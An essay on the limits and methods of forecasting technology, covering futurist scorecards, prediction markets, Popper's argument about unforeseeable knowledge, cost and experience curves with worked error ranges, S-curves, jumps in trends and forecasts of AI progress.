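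Two assessments from 2022 disagree about how well futurists predict inventions. For one of them, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research firm Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, science-fiction writers who had also made predictions about the real world. Arb rated whether each prediction had come true. Because there was no baseline for comparison, it also rated how difficult each prediction had been, from common knowledge at the time to a guess with no trend behind it. Asimov did well and Heinlein badly, and Karnofsky judged the overall record fine.

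Dan Luu, a software engineer who writes about technology, reached a much harsher conclusion later that year. He scored a longer list of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil and Alvin Toffler, and judged most of them to be right about 10% of the time or less. He also reviewed Arb's grading and thought much of it was too generous.

Some of the gap must come from the choice of people. A score for three novelists doesn't tell us how Kurzweil should have done, and many of the people on Luu's list made their names with bold predictions, which are more often wrong. But the scoring rules alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions, of which 10 are exactly right, 30 are right if read generously, 20 are too vague to judge and 40 are wrong. A lenient judge who sets the vague ones aside would report 40 out of 80, or 50%. A strict judge who agrees on all the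 facts but gives no credit for vagueness or near misses would report 10%.

The two men also wanted the answer for different reasons. Karnofsky wanted to know whether looking decades ahead is hopeless, and a few good predictions from people who weren't trying very hard are enough to suggest that it isn't. Luu was more interested in which forecasters and methods to believe. I think Luu's stricter rule is better for deciding what to fund, because a funder has to choose a reading of the prediction in advance and spend money on it, while a judge who already knows what happened can look for a reading that fits.

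### A million forecasts with probabilities attached

Online forecasting platforms remove much of this room for interpretation, because they publish a probability and settle each question by rules written beforehand. *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues, 2026) used four: Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. On the first three, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 70%. Metaculus collects and combines forecasts without trading.

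Researchers at Tel Aviv University scored 1,014,122 forecasts across twelve subjects and ten years, according to the Russian-language news report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026). The forecasts were made from a few hours to a few years ahead. Overall, they were well calibrated, even a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when much of the relevant information had yet to appear. They became more accurate after that mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

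Technology was one of the exceptions, because the platforms gave technology events too high a probability. They also overestimated the probability of events in military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated it for election events. An average over all subjects can hide these errors because some of them cancel out. The bias on technology may come partly from the questions, which are often about whether a product or result will arrive by a certain date. Projects tend to run late, so a forecaster who correctly expects a project to succeed can still score badly by underestimating the delay.

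The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) was impressed by the overall result, writing "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, was annoyed by this sort of enthusiasm, because calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A market that gave every team a 50% chance in every match would be perfectly calibrated. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in every match and was wrong 1% of the time would be slightly miscalibrated but far more informative, with a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.25 (lower is better). Decker is right that a funder should also ask for the Brier score, preferably for technology questions alone.

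The mix of questions matters for the same reason. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* puts sports at roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at over 80% on Polymarket. Dickerson and colleagues counted forecasts, not dollars, so the shares in their data may differ. A good average across such platforms could still depend a lot on weekly events, which give forecasters constant practice.

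A forecasting platform with a ten-year archive can't contain the result of a 25-year forecast. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected probabilities for events decades away, but its long-range questions are still unresolved. Platforms are also limited to questions that somebody has thought of. In August 1933, nobody could have posted a question about a nuclear chain reaction caused by neutrons, because Szilard had not yet had the idea.

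## Why is a discovery harder to foresee than most events?

Forecasters can list the possible results of an election or a border dispute in advance, but a discovery may be something nobody has thought of yet, as the chain reaction was before Szilard. The philosopher Karl Popper built a general argument on this difference in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief, common among Marxists, that history follows laws that let us predict its course, which he called historicism.

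### Popper's argument

The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces the argument from Popper's preface. His premises are that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He infers that nobody can predict the course of history. He concludes that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicists are attempting something impossible.

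Few people would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the one about scientific knowledge. Popper defended it by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood exactly how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a full proof. In 1982 he published a longer one, which aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, if a machine worked out on Monday what it would conclude on Friday, it would already have reached that conclusion on Monday.

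The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold the argument as a story, which he credited to Popper. A Stone Age forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it was already inventing it.

MacIntyre applied this argument only to radically new concepts. He thought Jules Verne's flying machines were not a counterexample, because anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas. Much of what research funders want to know about falls under this exception. A cheaper battery or a vaccine against a new virus is easy to describe in advance. Nearly all the work on a fusion power station remains after someone has described it, whereas describing a wheel comes close to inventing it.

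MacIntyre also tried to prove that the future of mathematics is unpredictable, but his argument fails. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could pick out even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's result only rules out a procedure that is right about every statement, and a forecaster can do well by putting probabilities on a few open problems and being right about most of them.

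*Popper and the Course of History*, a Mises Wire article from an American free-market institute, raises a more basic objection. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. By that definition we can't have any of it today, but this doesn't establish that such knowledge exists. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they can't know the right answers to questions whose right answers they don't know. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The writer still expects unforeseen knowledge to shape history, judging by the past.

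This objection refutes Popper's claim to have settled the matter by logic, but it matters little to a funder, who has plenty of historical evidence that people keep discovering things nobody expected.

Popper wrote that his conclusion refutes historical predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence the events predicted. Economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that trends exist and can be useful to observe. But he thought that a trend may stop when the conditions behind it change, so it can't support the sort of prediction astronomers make about eclipses. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself.

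The argument rules out foreseeing the content of a radically new discovery, but a forecaster often doesn't need the content. In 1975 an engineer could reasonably expect the chips of 1985 to hold many times more transistors, and could estimate how many, without knowing how manufacturers would fit them in. We need evidence, not just logic, to judge whether such estimates are reliable.

### Unknown difficulty and missing parts

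People also often misjudge machines they can already describe, which Popper's argument doesn't explain. One cause is that they don't know how hard the machine will be to build. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported on a poll in which most of his colleagues expected human-level artificial intelligence in 10 to 100 years. He added that they largely agreed hardware was not the chief obstacle. Discussing the poll in *Timing Technology*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen estimates that the computing resources of the time fell short by a factor of at least a million, judging by the later success of deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks.

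A factor of a million is about twenty doublings. If the computing power available for a given sum doubled every two years, better hardware alone would have supplied that increase in about forty years, from 1969 to roughly 2009. Deep learning had its first widely noticed successes around 2012. A researcher who knew the factor in 1969 could therefore have made a decent forecast by extending the hardware trend. Nobody knew it, because nobody had built a working system and measured how much computing it needed.

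Other inventions depend on parts that people in the field can't supply themselves. Engineers foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, but a good headset needs small, sharp screens, fast sensors and light batteries, all at a low price. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of the field, blames the cost of components for the failure of earlier consumer headsets. Tracking the wearer's head used to require magnetic, ultrasonic or optical equipment around the room. A camera on the headset can now track it, using calculations that would once have needed prohibitively expensive computers.

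Phone makers paid for many of the improvements that made virtual-reality headsets affordable by manufacturing billions of smartphones. No virtual-reality project could have paid for them all. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that someone could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars and in mid-2008 for about $500. If he is right, a forecaster in 1990 could have predicted when an affordable headset would become possible only by predicting the market for phones.

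Asking the specialists might not have helped. Luckey found that they had known for decades what was wrong with the equipment, but he thought researchers were reluctant to publish a paper concluding that they "should just not have a job for 20 years."

### Steps that do not resemble the goal

The virtual-reality researchers at least knew which parts they were missing. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book by the AI researchers Stanley and Lehman, argues that people often can't recognise a necessary step at all. Its main example is the vacuum tube, which controls an electric current as it passes through a vacuum. Engineers developed these tubes in the early twentieth century to detect and amplify radio and telephone signals. Later engineers realised the tubes could also act as very fast switches, and used about 18,000 of them in ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945.

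In the 1830s, Charles Babbage set out to build a programmable computer from gears, but he never finished it. An official who wanted better calculating machines in 1905 would probably have funded better gears too, since radio would have seemed unrelated.

Stanley had noticed something similar on Picbreeder, a website where visitors "breed" pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like from random variations. He accidentally bred a picture of a car from an alien face whose eyes turned into wheels. Almost every attractive picture on the site had a similar history, according to a University of Central Florida profile of Stanley (2015). When the researchers gave a computer program some of these pictures as targets, it mostly failed to reproduce them, even after thousands of generations.

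The experiment is a good illustration but weak evidence about science, because the program favoured variations that looked more like the target, which is a crude measure of progress. Research managers can use better measures, such as whether a component passes a test. Stanley and Lehman even suggest that the best way to reach the most ambitious discoveries is to have no objective. Operation Warp Speed had a definite objective and met its deadline for a first vaccine, probably because earlier research had supplied most of the steps. Their argument is strongest for goals many unknown steps away, like Babbage's.

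### Uses that nobody expected

People can also fail to see what an invention is for even after it is finished. Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says* reports that Nathan Rosenberg, a Stanford economist who studied technological change, made this point at a conference in June 1994. His examples included the telephone, the radio, the computer and the laser.

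The laser is the most striking of these examples because it came partly from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his part in the work, recalled that the laboratory's patent lawyers at first refused to patent it because they thought it had no relevance to telephones. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic optical-fibre cable, which carried laser light through glass, opened in 1988 and could carry 40,000. Cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

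The lawyers' view was more reasonable than it looks now. Fog and rain block a laser beam in the open air, and the glass of the time absorbed almost all the light within a few dozen metres. Manufacturers first made fibre clear enough for telephone lines in 1970. The case fits Rosenberg's general explanation, in the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty*, that new technologies are usually primitive at first and their success may depend on complementary inventions. Someone in 1960 could not have foreseen the laser's largest effect on telephones without also foreseeing a change in glassmaking.

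Rosenberg chose his examples because contemporaries had misjudged them, so, like the stories about Rutherford and Fermi, they can't show how often this happens.

### Secrecy

Forecasters may also not know about work that others have already done. In the 1970s cryptographers wanted a way for two strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the central idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT devised a practical system, called RSA after their initials, in 1977. But James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the MIT method in 1973. The agency kept both results secret until 1997.

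An outside expert in 1975 might reasonably have said that a practical system was many years away, although one had already existed for two years. The people best placed to describe the MIT discovery in advance were the few who had already discovered the same thing, as we would expect from Popper's argument.

Secrecy hides failures as well. Lanier said companies had run huge projects to make a consumer headset and never shown them to the public. He thought they had probably spent more than Facebook paid for Oculus, adjusted for inflation. That is one participant's guess, but if many such failures go unreported, anyone who counts only public attempts will overestimate the chance of success.

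### Right about the idea, wrong about the date

Several of these problems obscure when an advance will come more than whether it is possible, and Gwern's essay is mainly about the consequences of bad timing. It begins with a 1988 book in which Stewart Brand described the MIT Media Lab, a digital technology laboratory, and the future its members expected. Gwern found their expectations remarkably accurate. For instance, they foresaw how important a pocket-sized computer would be. But very few of the people who later grew rich from these ideas appear in the book. Those who do often had the right idea a few years too early or too late.

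Pets.com, which sold pet supplies online in the late 1990s, had the same problem. Its investors correctly believed that Americans would buy dog food over the internet, but its shares fell to almost nothing. Chewy, a later company in the same business, was worth about $30 billion in mid-2021.

A young company can go bankrupt before its forecast comes true. Suppose it has $60 million, spends $20 million a year and earns nothing until customers arrive. Its investors may do very well if customers arrive in the second year. But the money runs out after three years, so if customers don't arrive until the fifth, the investors lose as much as if no customers had ever come.

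A founder who waits for proof that the time is right may be too late. Other founders keep trying in case it is, and by the time everyone can see that it is, one of them may already dominate the market. It is also hard for investors to bet on an idea as a whole. Of the 272 car companies that existed in 1909, three became the market leaders, and two of those later went bankrupt.

Gwern's evidence about accuracy is fairly weak, because nobody scored the Media Lab's predictions and one celebrated laboratory is not a random sample. When researchers have scored broader collections of technology forecasts, well under half have succeeded. The evidence about cost is more persuasive, because a few clear cases are enough to show that investors can back the right idea and still be ruined.

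A research funder is usually in a better position than those investors. Gwern observes that research can sit unused until conditions are right, so work done ten years early may still be valuable later. A published measurement is more likely to last that long than a trained team, which will probably break up if the money stops. A funder who gets the date wrong can therefore still lose most of a grant's value when the grant pays for people or equipment that won't last.

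### Estimating how hard a technology is

Some people expect AI to produce near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology soon after it automates AI research. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a proposal from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, responds that people have put much more work into how capable the AIs might be than into how hard the technologies are to build. It tries to deal with this unknown difficulty directly.

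One proposal is for some researchers to pick one technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. They would then state their assumptions about AI, such as the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control, and use these to estimate how long the project would take or what resources it would need. The proposal cites, as the only known public example, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

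Part of the method is old. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation is

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so the fuelled rocket has to weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. With an exhaust speed of 2, which is generous for gunpowder, it has to weigh about 270 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which kind of fuel was worth pursuing long before anyone could build the rocket.

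Calculations like this could give a number in place of a vague feeling that something is far off, and could show which parts are missing. They also need no access to secret laboratories if the relevant science is public. But Tsiolkovsky could do his calculation because Newton's laws already covered rockets, while the researchers in Michie's poll had no comparable law for calculating how much computing intelligence requires.

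A design also describes only one route. Even if it works, someone may find an easier route that nobody has imagined yet, and if it has a hidden flaw, the job will be harder than estimated. Studying a design doesn't reveal unexpected uses, and nobody can use the method on a radically new invention, because nobody could define the technology concretely enough to study it.

Epoch AI's writers argue that even if nobody can model an AI far more intelligent than people, a weaker one can serve as a minimum for what it could do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, then smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but the writers think that finding would still help people see what they disagree about.

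The writers admit that they chose Tsiolkovsky and their other historical examples because they were successes, and that including failed attempts might make the record look much worse. They also defend the method as a way to show that a technology is feasible, which they consider easier than predicting exactly when it will exist. Yet their procedure ends with an estimate of how long the work would take, and at least one such estimate has clearly failed. In 1995, three years after publishing detailed designs for molecular machines, Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for the first assembler.

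## When can a past trend be trusted, and how wide should the error be?

In 1975 an engineer could estimate how many transistors a chip would hold in 1985 by extending the past trend. Gordon Moore of Intel had predicted that the number would double about every two years. His prediction, now called Moore's law, comes with no margin of error, and a funder choosing between two technologies needs one. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large the error is likely to be for a broader version of the law, in which a technology's cost falls by a roughly steady percentage each year. They tested this estimate on old price records.

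### A steady drift with random shocks

The model uses the natural logarithm of cost, because a steady percentage fall makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In its simplest form it is

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + μ + random shock

where μ is the drift, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, measures how much the yearly change usually varies. Each shock is permanent. If a shortage pushes the price up by 15% one year, later prices fall from that higher level instead of dropping back to the old line.

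To make a forecast, one takes the average yearly change over the past m years and assumes that it will continue for another τ years. The result can be wrong for two reasons. The first is that τ new shocks will arrive, each with variance K², which adds τK² to the variance of the error. The second is that the drift is only an estimate from m yearly changes, with a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in it repeats every year, so after τ years it adds τ²K²/m. Together,

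variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 10% a year, with K = 0.15 and m = 20 years of data. The forecast for ten years from now is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of today's cost. The variance of the error in log cost is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. To turn this into a range of costs, we divide and multiply the forecast by e^0.58, or about 1.8. The range is 20% to 62% of today's cost, and the true figure should fall inside it about two-thirds of the time.

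Over 20 years, the forecast is 12% of today's cost, with a range of 5% to 31%. The top of the range is nearly seven times the bottom, compared with about three times at ten years. The two sources of error are equal at 20 years because the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond 20 years, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend. A short record has the same effect. With only five years of data, the ten-year range would be 15% to 79%, even if K were known exactly.

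### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date as if later data were unknown. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, each using six years of data.

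The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a fraction, θ, of the previous year's shock to each new one. A value of θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors well. It has this effect on the worked example:

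| Cost as a share of today's | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 35% | 12% |
| Range with independent shocks | 20% to 62% | 5% to 31% |
| Range with correlated shocks | 16% to 76% | 3% to 44% |

The chance that the technology will be no cheaper in ten years than it is today also rises, from about 4% to about 9%.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it fitted the forecast errors. When they measured θ in the individual price records, the average was only about 0.25, too low to explain those errors. The larger value may therefore be making up for other faults in the model, such as occasional changes in the trend. Even so, this one adjustment worked for forecasts of almost every length from one to 20 years.

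The choice of technologies is a bigger problem for a funder. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose these 13 after looking at the full records, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Someone in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out. Inventions that never reached the market are also missing because they have no price history. The ranges in the table are therefore reasonable for a product with a long record of getting cheaper, such as solar panels, whose figures are close to those in the example. They are probably too narrow for a technology that has only just begun to improve.

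### Experience curves

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts depend only on time. An experience curve instead relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. In a 1936 study of aeroplanes, Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time this total doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the cost of solar panels falls by 23% per doubling.

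*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, although Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie with Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues also found very little difference between the two when they ran hindcasts on 51 technologies. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, did slightly better, but they gave it the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

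The two methods agree because production of most of these goods grew at a fairly steady rate. Cumulative production of solar panels grew by about 37% a year, or doubled every 2.2 years. A fall of 23% every 2.2 years equals a fall of about 11% a year, so both methods give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at that pace.

The experience curve and the time trend give different forecasts if the pace of production changes. If cumulative production took twice as long to double, the experience curve would predict that solar panels get only about 6% cheaper each year, while the time trend would still predict 11%. The difference matters to a government considering subsidies, because if making more panels lowers their cost, the government can bring the price down sooner by buying more of them. But people also buy more panels when the price falls, so the historical pattern doesn't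 prove that production was the cause, and Lafond and colleagues say nobody has established that it was.

Forecasters using an experience curve also have to make more choices than its simple formula suggests. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This assumes that the amount launched keeps growing at 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. Starting in 2010 is sensible because costs seem to have begun falling faster around then, but it means projecting 15 years of growth another 15 years ahead. *The structure of technological learning*, on equipment that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, finds that forecasts can differ substantially even when they assume the same fall in cost per doubling of experience. One reason is that forecasters have to decide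 how much experience with one design, or in one country, lowers costs for other designs or in other countries.

### Trend models against experts

Funders often ask specialists what a technology will cost instead of fitting a curve. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both approaches on six energy technologies. They checked forecasts from earlier expert surveys, and those that four trend models would have produced, against actual costs in 2019.

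According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from an Italian climate research centre involved in the study, the models' middle forecasts were closer than the experts' to the true cost for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were also much more likely to include the true cost. The experts' main fault seems to have been overconfidence. They also gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030, but it is too early to say whether those ranges are too narrow.

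Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would make the errors related. But with only six technologies, the pattern could also be chance. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors were unrelated, at least five of the six would err in the same direction about 22% of the time. The comparison also covers ten years at most, and Meng and colleagues warn against assuming that models would beat experts in most other cases.

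A new technology may have no cost history to put into a model. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2024), Sievert and colleagues get round this by asking experts how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site, then using the experience curves of similar technologies. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This seems a better use of experts than asking them for a price, but all three technologies were already successful enough to have a cost record to check against.

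### Curves that flatten

Growth often follows an S-shaped curve, speeding up at first and then levelling off. For example, the number of people who own a new device has to level off because it can't exceed the population. But fitting an S-curve to early data rarely predicts where growth will stop, for reasons Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021).

The most common S-curve is the logistic, in which

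growth per year = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the part in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. Suppose k is 40% a year and y has reached 5. Growth has slowed to 38% if the ceiling is 100, and to 39.8% if the ceiling is 1,000. Ordinary year-to-year fluctuations would easily hide this difference, even though one ceiling is ten times the other.

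Better data might not help either, because the real process may not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which growth is exactly exponential until it reaches half the ceiling. Before that point, even perfect measurements can't show where the ceiling is.

Fitted curves tend to place the slowdown close to the present. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others predicted an imminent peak for decades, while production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 used a more sophisticated version of the method to forecast a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

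*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, attributes part of this to the fitting programs, which make the curve flatten as early and as low as the settings allow. It recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling.

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* made a similar forecast about AI. It fitted S-curves to AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. The S-curve fitted the past data best, and it implied that progress would soon level off. But in November 2026 METR, which measures these horizons, reported that they were doubling about every 3.6 months.

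Exponential growth eventually ends, but early data rarely show when. An S-curve is more trustworthy once growth has clearly begun to slow, or when the ceiling is known for some other reason. For example, the share of households that own a telephone can't exceed 100%.

### Sudden jumps

Progress can also jump ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) measured such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and it is now 800. That gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took only five, so it counts as a 95-year jump.

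The researchers examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them. They found 88 such jumps in total, including 39 of more than a hundred years. Many of these came from patchy data, so the researchers also judged which ones clearly broke a well-established trend. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century. Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic, with a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

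These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, started from a list of 50 technologies and found 12 that seemed to involve a big jump. Its writer guessed that about four of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and thought even four might be too many. Four is 8% of the 50 technologies, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied.

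Whether something counts as a jump depends on the trend line and on what is measured. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend eleven times if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but never if one fits a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear leap per dollar.

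That may explain why Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in their cost data. In the worked example, a century of progress in one year would be a shock of about 70 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under their model. Their error ranges are therefore unreliable for records of speed, height or power, where such leaps have happened.

A surprising invention, such as the use of lasers in telephone cables, doesn't always break a trend. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, even though that period includes the switch from copper to optical fibre. Someone who extended the trend could have forecast capacity well without knowing which technology would supply it.

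### From a smooth curve to a useful prediction

An accurate forecast may still be of a different quantity from the one a funder needs. Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of a solar panel, but the price of solar electricity also depends on installation, interest rates and sunshine, and eventually on the cost of storage. A funder who wants to know when solar power will replace coal has to turn the forecast of panel prices into a forecast of electricity prices.

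The translation is harder for AI. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its average prediction error falls smoothly as the model and the amount of text grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler letters is

prediction error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became.

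Researchers have sometimes misread even this curve. An influential study in 2020 concluded that developers should increase the size of their models much faster than the amount of training text. Another in 2022 found that both should grow at the same rate. By then, developers had trained several large models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues found that small experiments are especially easy to get wrong, because small models are sensitive to their training settings. They saw no pattern when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate curve.

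If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* argues that even a correct curve doesn't tell us what we want to know, which is what a future model will be able to do. Its example is perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is the same as if there were 20 equally likely options. We can project when perplexity will reach 10, but nobody can say how well a model with that score will play chess until someone builds and tests it.

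This is somewhat too strong for abilities that researchers already measure. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests of language models. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as prediction error fell. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no usable pattern.

Some of those failures may come from how researchers ran the tests. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down as models improved in one study, but followed a clean trend in another. The studies differed in several ways, including how many answers a model could choose from. Better testing might therefore raise the 39%, but a funder can't assume that a particular ability will be predictable.

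*Small-Scale Experiments* also cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever their prediction error is the same, even if they differ in size or design. But someone still has to test one model at a given error to learn which abilities correspond to it.

### Erdil's case for judging the difficulty of the task

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gives a partial answer in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He thinks trends are often the better guide for tasks that AI can already do at least passably. There is no useful trend for tasks it can't do at all, so he thinks forecasters should estimate how hard those tasks are.

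His main evidence is that people have repeatedly expected future AI to be a better version of current AI. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. This soon proved wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It didn't include answering questions, programming or mathematics, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025.

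Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed automating 23% of it would be worthwhile. That comes to 4.6% of all work, on which he expected total costs to fall by about 15%. Erdil thinks this is a fair estimate for slightly better language models, but it leaves out work that AI might learn to do during those ten years.

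Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a machine of some kind can do these tasks. He assumes the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by age 30, so learning what an adult knows takes about 10²⁴ operations. AI developers had first used more than that to train a single model about two years before he wrote. They also had enough data for most tasks, so what they lacked was a learning method as good as the brain's.

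Evolution found a method of producing human-level intelligence, and physical limits imply that it used no more than 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil estimated that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, and that this total would grow about 1,000-fold by 2030. He assumed that the number needed to find a method was equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between the current total and 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰, there are 15 such factors, and developers would cover three of them by 2030, so they would have a 20% chance of finding a method by then. He halved this to 10% because the model might be wrong, then argued that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was significantly higher, since developers could make up for a worse method by using more computing power.

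Erdil is right that a flat line of failures is weak evidence about when success will come. But his examples are forecasts that failed, so they can't show how often extrapolation works. His own estimate also depends heavily on an upper limit for the number of operations evolution needed, which nobody can check. Evolution may have needed far fewer operations than physics allows. If the limit were 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same calculation would give 50% instead of 20%.

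There is also no set of hindcasts to show how far off such estimates usually are. The best-known forecast of this type is from 1999, when Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029.

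## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Kurzweil's forecast still has about three years left, but the target dates of many shorter-term AI forecasts have passed, and most of those forecasts underestimated progress. Simon and Minsky overestimated it, expecting human-level machines decades too soon. Users of online forecasting platforms also tend to give technology events too high a probability.

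### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants made forecasts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

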